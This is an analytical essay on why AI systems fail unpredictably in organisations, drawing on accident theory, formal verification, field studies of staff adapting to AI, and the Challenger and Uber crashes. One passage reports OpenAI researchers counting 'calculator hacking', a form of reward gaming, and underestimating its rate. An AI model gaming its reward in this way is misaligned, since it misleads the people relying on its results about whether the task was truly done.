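Organisations can learn much more from an epistemic accident than from a normal one. The exact sequence of faults at Three Mile Island might not recur in ten thousand years, and engineers learned almost nothing about valves from it. But a false belief will keep causing accidents until someone finds it. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months of each other because stress had cracked the metal at the corners of their square windows. The first aircraft fell into the sea, and investigators could not work out why until after the second crash. Flight 243 landed, so engineers could examine it and change how they looked for cracks. Downer noted that nothing like it had happened again by 2010.

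Downer thinks that airliners have become so safe partly because of this kind of learning. Manufacturers have kept to very similar designs over tens of millions of flights, so the lessons of old accidents still apply. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer concludes that other industries cannot easily copy this record. AI developers seem badly placed to do so, because they often replace a model within months and the next one may fail in different ways. But they can record and replay millions of interactions with a model, which should let them find false beliefs faster than aircraft engineers can.

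After a normal accident, it may be unfair to blame the operator who overlooked one stuck valve among many harmless faults. But somebody decided to build a complex, tightly coupled system, and people can reasonably ask whether that decision was justified. Perrow held that the only sure defence against normal accidents is not to build some systems at all.

There may be nobody to blame for an epistemic accident the first time, but that excuse no longer holds once the danger is known. In the 1990s researchers found that a genetically modified bacterium killed wheat in living soil, a danger that tests in sterile soil could not have revealed. Downer writes that if regulators relied on sterile soil again and a disaster followed, it would not be an epistemic accident.

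Downer recognises that organisations could use his idea as an excuse, and he has no simple rule for telling which failures really were blameless. He points out that nobody punishes scientists when later work overturns their ideas about cancer. The comparison is imperfect, because a firm that deploys an AI system profits from it while other people bear much of the risk.

### Organisations with few accidents

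Some organisations, known as high-reliability organisations, run hazardous systems with very few accidents. A group of researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control to find out how. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that people and AI systems doing high-risk work together would also need to become high-reliability organisations.

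This research shows that management matters, but a good record doesn't prove that the risk has gone. An organisation that averages one disaster every ten years would still have about a 5 per cent chance of going 30 years without one. Researchers also chose these organisations for their good records, so some may have been lucky. Commercial aviation is better evidence because there have been so many flights. Perrow could agree with all of this, since he claimed only that some accidents are inevitable. But if good management can make them rare enough, deployers may reasonably accept the remaining risk.

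A more awkward objection is that almost nothing could count against Perrow's theory. If a complex plant has an accident, a supporter can call it a normal accident. If the plant has none, the supporter can say that it has not run long enough. If investigators discover that managers ignored warnings, the supporter can say that the accident was not a normal one.

Even specialists disagree about which accidents are normal. Maas lists Challenger among the disasters explained with the theory, although Perrow did not think it was a normal accident. Perrow did count the DC-10's cargo door failures as normal accidents, but Downer excludes them because they came from a single fault. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, count even Three Mile Island among the disasters whose hazards people knew about beforehand.

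Downer replies that the normal accident is an idealised category, which can be useful even if real cases fit it imperfectly. This reasonably defends the claim that such accidents can happen, but it does not help a deployer estimate how likely they are. Researchers would have to rate the complexity and coupling of many systems in advance, then check whether those with high ratings had more such accidents.

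### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Downer's argument depends on the limits of testing, and engineers now have an alternative for much more software than before. A mathematical proof can cover every case within stated limits, not only the cases that someone tries, and a computer can check each step. Such proofs used to require years of expert work. *Anthropic's LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

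EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, the places where test programs feed data into the libraries. The proofs guarantee that the programs will not crash or misuse memory on the specified inputs, all under 64 megabytes. This makes the programs more predictable, because people no longer have to worry that an untested input within those limits will cause a crash. If such proofs become common, there will also be fewer small faults to combine into normal accidents.

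The proofs concern ordinary code, not the behaviour of a neural network. A finished network is a fixed mathematical function, and people can prove things about functions, so Maas (2018) went too far in writing that a formal proof of a network's behaviour was impossible. It is often harder to say what to prove. For example, there is no agreed formula for a fair benefits decision. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that engineers cannot verify a property until they have stated it, and that they cannot even express some properties in TLA+, a widely used language for specifying software.

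A specification can also be precise and wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined a set of programming problems that researchers use to test whether AI can write code and prove it correct. They found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, although the creators of the set had accepted every one. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports a similar problem in mathematics, where about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed, so their proofs could be correct and still prove the wrong statement.

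Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work is moving to the specifications and the models of the world behind them. AI can help with some of this work, and Sosso and colleagues used AI agents to find the faulty specifications. But an agent can only compare a specification with what people seem to have meant, and sometimes people have not yet realised what they want. The benefits office that recovered thousands of tiny overpayments, for example, would willingly have specified that its model should flag every overpaid claim.

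A proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the program. Anthropic's proofs assume that a real processor and operating system behave like the models of them that Claude used. Suppose Boeing had proved that its straps would stop any tear up to 40 inches long. Even a flawless proof would not have kept the roof on Flight 243, because the engineers were wrong about how long a tear could be.

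## How use inside organisations makes AI systems harder to predict

When an organisation gives its staff an AI system, they change how they work, and those changes can affect what the system does next. Researchers in information systems and management argue that this makes AI harder to predict in use than in testing, because some of the behaviour that matters does not exist until the system is in service. Boeing's engineers did not face this problem when they misjudged how metal cracks, because testing the metal did not change how it cracked.

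### How staff and system change each other

Suppose the benefits office's fraud model takes account of a box that caseworkers tick when a claimant's income varies from month to month. The process might go like this:

1. Staff adapt to the system. Caseworkers notice that a tick often leads to a flag, and every flag means an hour of paperwork. They start leaving the box blank for claimants they trust.
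2. The data change. Of 1,000 claimants with varying incomes, 50 are committing fraud. While caseworkers ticked the box for all 1,000, a tick meant a 5 per cent chance of fraud. Now they leave it blank for 600 people, of whom only 10 are committing fraud. The other 400 include 40 frauds, so a tick means a 10 per cent chance.
3. The supplier adapts. It retrains the model on recent records, and the new version associates a tick with twice the risk. The supplier knows nothing about the caseworkers' habit.
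4. New uses appear. A manager notices that high scores tend to go with difficult cases, and starts using them to share out work between teams. Caseworkers now have another reason to think about which boxes they tick, and the cycle begins again.

A new recruit who follows the instructions on the form will tick the box for everyone with a varying income. The model will then put these claimants' risk at 10 per cent when the true figure is 5 per cent. No test before launch could have revealed this, because the habit did not exist yet. Testing the new version on recent records would not reveal it either, because staff with the habit filled in those records.

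If nobody retrains the model, the third step does not happen, but the others still can. The model applies the same function to inputs that no longer mean what they did. Staff may also adapt by checking the model's output less, a tendency called automation bias.

Prediction is still possible. An experienced manager might have guessed that caseworkers would avoid an hour of paperwork, and a trial of a few months might have confirmed it. But a trial shows only how one group of staff adapts in the first few months.

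### What machine learning adds

Researchers knew long before modern AI that staff can use a technology in ways its designers never planned. Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, traces this idea through earlier research on technology at work. In one study she cites, pharmacists developed so many ways around a dispensing system that they could eventually do without it. Unlike the dispensing system, a machine-learning system might retrain itself on its users' habits.

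In *Working and organizing in the age of the learning algorithm* (2018), Faraj, Pachidi and Sayegh argued that learning algorithms differ from earlier technologies partly because they help create the conditions they are supposed to describe. If an organisation uses a score to choose which claims to investigate, the score also affects which frauds end up in its records.

In *Special Issue Editor's Comments*, an introduction to research on managing AI, Berente, Gu and colleagues (2021) identify three facets of the technology: autonomy, learning and inscrutability. Autonomy means the system acts without a person deciding every case, so a change can affect many people before anyone notices. Learning lets the system pick up staff habits, and inscrutability makes it hard for anyone to see that this has happened. All three come in degrees. For example, an office has much more time to notice a problem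 if its supplier retrains the model once a year rather than every night.

People who work on AI often blame its surprises on bad data. Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues interviewed 26 people for *Good systems, bad data* (2020), eight of whom worked on the technology, ten on policy and eight on law. Many attributed harmful or unexpected results to incomplete or biased data and treated the algorithm as neutral. This explanation would be partly right in the benefits office, where the records became misleading because caseworkers were responding to the model. The same group concluded in *Many hands make many fingers to point* (2023) that people need to be able to challenge AI systems and adjust them in use, because the systems' effects can be unpredictable.

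### The chip designers

*The unknowability of autonomous tools and the liminal experience of their use* (Zhang, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) makes the boldest claim. It argues that when tools learn and take novel actions, the relationship between their inputs and outputs is "unknowable to human agents", both before and after the fact. This would make such tools permanently unpredictable and opaque. Earlier theories of sociotechnical systems assumed that people could always work out afterwards how a technology's inputs had led to its outputs, and could sometimes do so beforehand.

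Their evidence comes from one of the world's largest semiconductor manufacturers, where designers used two families of software. An earlier doctoral thesis, Zhang's *Three Essays on Digital Evolution* (2016), describes the same comparison at a manufacturer it calls ChipCo, very probably the same company. Zhang carried out 53 interviews there over three years: 21 about the automated approach, seven about the traditional one, 20 with management and five with the people who made the tools.

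The designers turned a description of a circuit's logic into a physical layout, placing and wiring the components within limits on timing, power and electrical noise. Traditionally, software drafted a schematic, and the designer revised it and then placed the components largely by hand. With the automated tools, the designer supplied constraints and settings, and the software generated the layout directly. If the result was poor, the designer changed the settings and ran the software again.

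Zhang and colleagues found that designers with traditional tools knew what a given input would produce, while those with automated tools were continually surprised. The second group worked in what the researchers call a liminal state, in which the design was always still emerging and its status was ambiguous. They moved it forward along several paths at once instead of completing one step after another. In Warwick Business School's *How new AI tools are changing the face of design*, Zhang says these designers experimented by setting up a range of trials, letting the tool carry them out, learning what they could from the results and starting again. Seidel, Berente and colleagues (2018) found a similar way of working at the games company Ubisoft, where designers built a virtual world by experimenting with autonomous tools until they liked the outcome.

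ChipCo also shows how adaptation can spread through an organisation. To save time, the teams responsible for the logic, the tools and the physical layout all started each project at the same time. Each team first assumed that the others would work as they had on the previous project, then had to revise its own work as the others changed theirs. The software could also improve quickly. One team's design cycle fell from a week to two days in less than a year, even though it used the traditional approach.

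### Whether the tools are really unknowable

The designers' experimenting is evidence against the strong claim, because changing the settings and running the tool again makes sense only if designers learn something from the results about how settings affect layouts. Designers also finished automated layouts by hand near the end of a project to reduce the risk from the tool, so they understood the layouts well enough to correct them.

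The designers could also tell whether a layout was good. Lindberg, one of the paper's authors, says in Stevens Institute of Technology's *A.I. Chips Away at How Designers Create Semiconductors* that this is why they trust the tool, though they cannot say why a layout took the form it did. For most purposes the company needed to predict only whether the chip would be fast enough and stay cool, but the study does not report how well anyone could predict that.

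Who lacks the knowledge also matters. The separate team that made ChipCo's tools may have been able to explain results that baffled the designers. Lindberg adds that chip companies are increasingly hiring software engineers, who understand the tools better than electrical engineers do but chips less well. A company that makes this change may end up with fewer people who can explain a strange layout, even if the software stays the same.

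Research on language models gives further evidence that some outputs can be explained after the fact, contrary to the claim that nobody can ever know why a model produced them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes two ways to understand a model. Researchers can study its behaviour, or they can use mechanistic interpretability to look for the causes of an output inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas between the question and the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered Sacramento. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried at the time.

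So "unknowable" is too strong, and "unknown to the people using it" fits the evidence better. The distinction may not help deployers much in the short term, since few offices can analyse the inner workings of a neural network. Interpretability would also solve only part of the benefits office's problem. A perfect explanation of a wrongful flag would show that the tick had raised the score, but not that caseworkers had stopped ticking the box for people they trusted, because that happened in the office.

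### Radiologists, police officers and a sepsis alarm

Several field studies followed professionals as they got used to AI systems that could not explain their outputs. These systems were much less capable than today's, but the studies are still some of the best evidence on how staff adapt.

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, who used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate bone age. In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement without explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department consistently took the AI results into account in their final decisions. They had developed ways of questioning a result, such as looking at the image again to see what might have produced it. Radiologists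 in the other two departments had not, and the tools had little influence on their judgements. The tools and tasks differed, so these departments are harder to compare than the two coal faces in Durham. Still, nobody could have predicted how the tools would affect diagnoses from the tools' accuracy alone.

Waardenburg studied predictive policing in the Dutch police during four years of doctoral research. The software forecast where crime would occur, and intelligence officers at first just passed its forecasts on to police managers. Then they began to interpret the forecasts, though they could not see how the algorithm had reached them. Eventually they became curators, choosing what to pass on and substituting their own judgement for the algorithm's. By then, testing only the algorithm would not have shown where the police would go, because the algorithm no longer determined that.

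The officers who supplied the data adapted as well. Waardenburg found that officers on the street anticipated the work of recording an incident. Some avoided certain work altogether as a result, and some departed from protocol because of the categories they would later have to fill in. If officers avoid incidents that are tiresome to record, the database will contain fewer of them, and an algorithm trained on it will underestimate how often they happen. The first two steps of the mechanism therefore appear in this study, but it does not measure how much this changed the forecasts.

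A team of doctors and computer scientists at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built Sepsis Watch, which estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) describes the project before its full launch, based on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. The team had trained the model on 80 per cent of the records from 51,697 hospital admissions and used the rest to check it.

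The team worried about how staff would react. Nurses had dismissed 63.4 per cent of the alerts from an earlier, cruder warning system. Staff would ignore Sepsis Watch if it raised too many alarms, but patients would come to harm if it raised too few. The team also knew that its tests had established little. One of the project's leaders told Elish that the model worked for first episodes of sepsis at Duke, in patients who had not yet gone to intensive care, and that any other hospital or ward would need fresh checks.

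The team tested the model during a silent period, which can measure accuracy but not how staff respond to the scores. Once doctors act on the scores, the records become harder to interpret. If a correct warning leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the case looks like a false alarm. A developer who retrained the model on such cases without allowing for the treatment would teach it not to flag some patients like those it had helped to save. Sendak and colleagues, who included the developers, recommended continuing feedback from the tool's users in *"The human body is a black box"* (2020), and treated the tool as part of a sociotechnical system that had to fit existing work.

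### Engineers who have to answer for the output

Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI for uses including healthcare, industrial processes and vehicles. All six were concerned about unpredictable behaviour, and the researchers concluded that developers regarded some of it as inevitable. To deal with it, one developer used the system only in confined spaces, another prepared backup systems, and some planned little more than to react and apologise.

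The developer of the healthcare system had more success by removing some of its functions and using machine learning for less of the work. Unexplained results became rarer, and the company had been able to explain "all of the faulty results so far". The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, also chose to restrict what its models could do. The healthcare case is weak evidence, because it relies on one developer's account and the company could explain only the faults it had found. But it suggests that developers can partly choose how unpredictable and opaque a system will be, if they are willing to give up some of what it can do.

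By 2026 the engineers themselves were using AI to write software. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) studies a Danish company of 1,200 people whose products support public health, government administration and taxation. The company introduced GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but abandoned it three months later because engineers complained about the quality of its code. It then switched to Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Desktop. It encouraged each project to experiment with them and share what it learned, rather than prescribing how people should use them.

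Alami and colleagues interviewed 21 people about a year after the programme began. They use "accountability anxiety" to mean the worry about having to answer for work one cannot fully vouch for, and "uncertainty distress" to mean the strain of not knowing what to learn or prepare for when the technology keeps changing. The table shows how many people in each role described each problem.

| | Software engineers (10) | Testers (3) | Architects (3) | Senior managers (5) |
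|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability anxiety | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Uncertainty distress | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavier mental workload | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One engineer had to make notifications work on both Android and Apple phones and didn't know how. He stopped feeling stressed about the task because he knew Claude could analyse the problem and propose a solution, but he wondered, "Can I stand behind it?" Other engineers read the output line by line because they were accountable for it. One said the work would go much faster if engineers weren't responsible for the code.

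The tools also changed faster than people could settle into a way of using them. One engineer asked how he could "establish a consistent workflow in this volatility", and another thought the company's strategy of experimenting and sharing no longer worked because the tools changed so quickly. Some people did not share their experiments because they were unsure whether the rules allowed such experiments. The company therefore knew less about how its staff were using AI than it had assumed in its strategy.

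The finding that all ten engineers felt accountability anxiety is less striking because they were volunteers and the interview guide included a question about how it felt to be responsible for code they had not written. The study also did not count how often the code behaved unexpectedly, and an engineer's anxiety may not match how well the code works.

### Language models and agents among colleagues

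Staff often start using language models without telling anyone. *Configuration Work* (2025) describes how workers adopt these tools in their routines on their own initiative, then hide or play down their use because colleagues may consider it lazy or unethical. New uses appear, which is the fourth step of the mechanism, but managers cannot see them. An organisation can hardly predict what its AI systems will do if it doesn't know which systems its staff are using, or for what.

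Agents make prediction harder because they can start work that nobody requested. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that joined more than 20 teams at the large technology company where the researchers work. It could read a team's chats and documents, report software faults, schedule meetings and suggest that people take a distracting argument elsewhere. Over five months, the teams and the agent exchanged more than 41,000 messages, and the agent sent over 11,000 of them. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, deliberately including some who liked the agent and some who did not.

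Despite its broad abilities, the agent had trouble with the unwritten rules of teamwork, and this disrupted people's work. Users did not agree on what it was or how to treat it, so each person worked this out separately. Many felt that it should gradually earn the freedom to act on its own. The researchers used the agent to explore how people react to such a colleague, not to evaluate it as a product, so they do not report an error rate.

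The company's setup shows why tests of a model reveal only part of what an agent will do. Each team had its own copy of the agent, with its own memory, files and optional instructions. Anyone could tag a message or document to stop the agent reading it, so if a team used the tag often, its copy would have incomplete information about the team's work. Meanwhile, the developers used what they learned from the teams to improve the agent. After five months, the company had more than 20 versions with different histories.

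*Workerville* (2026) argues that an agent's behaviour depends on its memory and its interactions with supervisors and colleagues, as well as on the model and the task. It proposes measuring these influences with concepts from the study of human organisations. If the argument is right, an agent that passed a safety test in one department might need testing again before it moved to another.

### Surprised staff and unpredictable systems

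In nearly all these organisations, people changed their work in response to an AI system, and different groups changed it in different ways. This is good evidence that testing a model by itself is not enough to foresee the effects of deploying it. It is weaker evidence that the systems were unpredictable, because the researchers mostly recorded what staff experienced. None compared forecasts with outcomes, which Zhou and colleagues' definition of unpredictability would require.

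People's surprise at an AI system can overstate or understate how unpredictable it is. The chip designers were surprised by layouts that the makers of the tools might have expected. A caseworker who has stopped checking a fraud score will never be surprised by it, however erratic it is. Surprise also fades as people get used to a system, whether or not they get better at predicting it.

In a better study, staff would predict each output before seeing it, and a statistical forecaster would predict it from the same records. If the forecaster did much better, the staff would need training or more information. If both did badly, the system itself would be hard to predict, at least with current methods. Repeating the test every few months would show whether use was making the system more or less predictable.

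Use might well make AI systems more predictable. The radiologists who questioned their tool's results were learning when to rely on it, and the healthcare developer made a system easier to explain by cutting it back. None of these studies measured how well people could forecast a system at each of the mechanism's four steps within one organisation. The studies show that use changes AI systems and the work around them, but it is still unknown how often this makes the systems harder to predict.

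## The objection that most AI failures could have been foreseen

Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew beforehand about the hazards behind Chernobyl, Bhopal, Fukushima and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. They call it a misconception that these disasters were freak results of complexity. They think AI is going the same way, partly because developers treat it as a wholly new technology and so ignore what other industries learned from accidents. If they are right, AI failures that are called unpredictable often happen because organisations did not look for hazards or ignored warnings, rather than because nobody could have known.

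### Six lessons and where they come from

Kroll and colleagues set out six "unlearned lessons". The table gives one past case and one AI example for each.

| Lesson | Past case | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risks | NASA launched Challenger in weather too cold for its seals | A health-care model used cost to measure how ill patients were |
| Incentives can work against safety | Boeing cited a control system's record on a military tanker as evidence that it was safe on the 737 MAX, where it worked differently | Firms reward staff for releases, and safety reviewers cannot veto a launch |
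| Constant rush uses up safety margins | The US Navy lost the submarine *Scorpion* after cutting safety work from its overhaul | Firms ship trial versions that customers come to depend on |
| Staff hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a stress test gave an unwelcome result | Meta ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram and teenage girls, according to a former employee |
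| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | Operators at Chernobyl insisted that they had followed procedure | Developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Organisations push responsibility onto operators | Pilots took most of the blame for the crash of Air France Flight 447, although the automation had contributed | Prosecutors charged the safety driver of an Uber test car |

Of the AI examples, only the health-care model, Instagram and the Uber car are specific cases that anyone can examine. The others are general complaints about the industry. The lesson about safe parts also fits poorly with the main claim, because it repeats Perrow's own point that sound components can interact in ways nobody foresaw.

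The health-care model is a much better example for the objection. It was meant to direct care to high-risk patients, and its developers used each patient's past costs as a proxy for medical need. As Kroll and colleagues recount, Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that this underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the American health system spends less for the same condition. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but patients in the first cost $10,000 a year and those in the second $8,000. A programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000 will admit all of the first group and none of the second, even if the model predicts costs perfectly.

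The developers had worried about bias and still missed it. Yet anyone could have found the fault by asking whether equally ill patients cost the same, without seeing inside the model.

### What NASA knew about Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, had warned against launching. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’*. Although this looks like a case of people ignoring a known hazard, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded after years of research that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct". Her conclusion contradicted the official report and the assumption that had led her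 to study the launch, that it was a typical case of misconduct.

Vaughan called what she found the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had been seeing problems with the O-rings since the late 1970s. Each time, they acknowledged the possible danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. But they compared each new problem with what they had accepted last time, not with the original standard, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. The warnings were also less clear than they look now, because a flight with damage might be followed by one without, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book, adds that knowledge was scattered among groups that tended to keep it to themselves.

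The same thing could easily happen with software updates. Suppose the benefits office accepts any new version of its fraud model that makes at most a tenth more errors than the version before. After ten updates, the error rate could have risen from 2 per cent to 5.2 per cent, an increase nobody would have agreed to in one step.

Vaughan's account only partly supports Kroll and colleagues. People at NASA had the information, and a few engineers understood it correctly, but the organisation had persuaded itself that the risk was acceptable. An inspector who asked whether NASA knew about the O-ring problem would have heard that it did and had it under control.

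### Opacity as an excuse

Joshua Kroll had already made part of the argument alone in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), which objects to the idea that some computer systems are black boxes that nobody can understand. He argues that whoever deployed a system must have decided that it was fit for some purpose, and that other people can ask for the reasons. He calls it malpractice to deploy a system without good reasons. Outsiders often cannot get an answer, but Kroll blames this on the organisation's power, not on the technology. For example, *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* points out that companies can use trade secrecy to hide even a simple decision tree, although anyone who saw it could follow it.

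This objection works better against the claim that AI is opaque than against the claim that it is unpredictable. Someone can know why an office bought a fraud model without being able to predict which claims it will flag. An organisation's reasons may also be good but depend on a false belief, as Boeing's did before Aloha Airlines Flight 243.

Kroll accepts that designers cannot foresee everything. Doctors can't either, and we still expect them to meet a standard of care. More usefully, he claims that people can review and constrain a system even when they cannot foresee exactly how it will behave. The death of a pedestrian in Arizona that same year illustrates this.

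### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated the crash and reconstructed what the software had done.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before briefly labelling her a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movements and treated her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted a little longer, the software assumed that she was travelling along her lane, and it never detected that she was crossing the road.

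The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision. It then waited one second, because Uber had added a delay to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded a warning and began to slow gently, hitting Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber relied on a human operator to deal with such emergencies. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also criticised Arizona's weak oversight and noted that Herzberg, who had taken drugs, was crossing outside a crosswalk.

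In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) reanalysed the crash using 48 public reports, including the NTSB's findings, Uber's safety reviews and press investigations. He sorted the causes into five domains of risk. The table uses these domains to separate what Uber knew or could have found out from what would have been hard to foresee.

| Domain | Known, or possible to find out | Hard to foresee |
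|---|---|---|
| Structural: how the parts affect each other | In the worst emergencies, everything depended on one person's attention | That changing labels, the one-second delay and a distracted operator would coincide |
| Organisational: roles and supervision | People who monitor automation tend to stop paying attention | When this operator would look down |
| Technological: what the equipment can do | The software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks | Which labels it would give a woman pushing a bicycle |
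| Epistemic: how the organisation learns | Test cars regularly met such pedestrians | Faults that no test or simulation had yet revealed |
| Cultural: shared values and habits | Managers wanted more miles and smoother rides, and staff could not halt the tests | Very little, since managers had set these priorities |

Most of what was hard to foresee was the timing and detail of the failures. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, but its software did not account for them.

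Uber had also removed some of its protections. Five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, although, as Fortune (2019) notes, other companies such as Cruise used two. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the video. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because of possible radar interference. In a later test with a crash dummy, a standard Volvo either stopped in time or hit the dummy much more slowly.

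One warning came a few days before the crash, when a manager advised against driving the cars "more than is necessary". Macrae took this from press reports, as he did much of his evidence about Uber's culture, so it is less reliable than the NTSB's record of what the car did.

Uber resumed testing nine months later with two operators in each car and the Volvo's automatic braking switched on. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for jaywalkers. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Its engineers were clearly able to fix the faults, but by then they knew which crash they had to prevent.

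### How much hindsight explains

After an accident, the warning that came true is easy to pick out. Suppose engineers at a company raise 1,000 plausible concerns a year, and one is followed by a death. Investigators will find that one and ask why nobody acted on it. But beforehand, nothing distinguished it from the other 999, and the company could not have stopped work for every concern.

Kroll and colleagues are open to this criticism because they started with disasters and looked back for causes. They did not compare these organisations with others that had the same rush and incentives but no disaster. They write that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the information technology industry. If so, finding those preconditions at a firm is weak evidence that it is about to have an accident. Macrae studied a single crash and calls his framework provisional.

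Some of these failures were foreseeable without hindsight, though. A fairer test is whether somebody had recorded the hazard before the accident and whether a reasonable precaution was available then. Uber fails on both counts. Its own training covered jaywalkers, and it could have kept the second operator. NASA's contractor had a warning from its engineers and could have waited for warmer weather. The health-care developers are harder to judge, because they had worried about bias in general but had not noticed this source of it. Boeing's engineers do best on this test, since they had taken precautions against metal fatigue but were wrong about how the cracks would spread.

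### Foreseeing a kind of failure

Much of the dispute disappears once we separate foreseeing a kind of failure from foreseeing a particular instance of it. Uber did not need to know that its software would misclassify Elaine Herzberg on North Mill Avenue that night to foresee that it would sooner or later misclassify somebody crossing away from a crosswalk. Similarly, the NTSB expected an experimental system to misclassify objects, and criticised Uber for having too few safeguards for when it did.

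Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one run in 100, the software misreads one in 50 of those pedestrians, and the operator is looking away a third of the time. These rates are invented, except the operator's, which comes from the fatal trip. Over 50,000 runs, the cars would meet 500 such pedestrians and misread 10 of them, about three while the operator was looking away. A company with figures like these could expect a few very dangerous moments but couldn't predict when they would happen. It wouldn't need to predict the timing to guard against them, because brakes that respond to anyone in the road would work whenever they happened.

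Perrow's argument that nobody can list every dangerous combination of faults is mainly about particular accidents. But his theory also predicts that some kinds of plant will have accidents, so an organisation that builds one cannot say it had no warning. Kroll and colleagues mostly show that people knew about kinds of hazard. People can know about a kind of hazard and still be unable to foresee a particular accident that results from it.

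However, a kind of failure can be defined as broadly as anyone likes. "Something will go wrong" covers every failure without helping to prevent any. It seems fair to criticise an organisation for missing a kind of failure only if a description of it would have pointed to an affordable precaution. "The software will misread jaywalkers" meets this test. "The model will find overpayments too small to be worth recovering" also meets it, because the benefits office could have set a minimum sum to recover.

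Whether anyone would have thought of that description depends on whom the office asked. A caseworker who had spent years recovering debts might have thought of it immediately. Kroll similarly says that journalism scholars may have found fake news on social media much easier to anticipate than programmers did.

Some real disagreement remains:

- An organisation can foresee a kind of failure and still be wrong about how to prevent it, as Boeing was about tears in the fuselage. This is the sort of case Downer had in mind, and better listening would not necessarily have helped.
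- Knowing about a kind of failure is different from knowing how common it will be. OpenAI's researchers were already counting cases of "calculator hacking" when they badly underestimated its rate.
- Perrow thought that extra safeguards add complexity and can cause new accidents. Kroll and colleagues follow the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks they can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system. Uber's experience offers something to each side. The Volvo's brakes threatened to interfere with Uber's sensors, but engineers later solved the problem by changing a radar frequency.

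No one has a good count, either, of how many AI failures were of a foreseeable kind. Kroll and colleagues give convincing examples, but examples cannot show that most failures are foreseeable. Before a system launches, researchers could ask deployers and outsiders to list separately the kinds of failure they expect, and then count how many later failures fit either list.

### Why the label matters

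Kroll writes that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes" for its failures. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* notes that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave a similar warning two decades earlier, that people used the inevitability of software bugs as an excuse to stop worrying about them.

A company that runs no simulations, does not review near misses and discourages staff from collecting safety data can truthfully say that it did not foresee an accident. If that excuses it, then the less a company finds out about its risks, the more easily it can avoid blame, and some firms may even profit from not finding out.

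The label also affects whether anyone learns from the failure. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the side of a truck, killing the driver. Another did almost exactly the same in 2019. Even if Tesla could not have foreseen the first crash, the second was not a new kind of failure.

But calling every failure foreseeable can do harm too. If NASA had only punished the managers who approved the launch, their successors could have gone on comparing each problem with the last one. People who expect punishment are also less likely to report near misses, which is why, as Macrae notes, the aviation industry keeps safety investigations separate from those that decide liability.

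A written record made before deployment would make such arguments easier to settle. Kroll and colleagues recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and suggests reasons why. If the benefits office kept the list, along with its reasons for dismissing any suggestions, an investigator could later check what it had considered. They warn that such paperwork can become a mere formality, and a team that wanted an excuse could write a short list. Asking caseworkers and claimants to write their own lists would make that harder.

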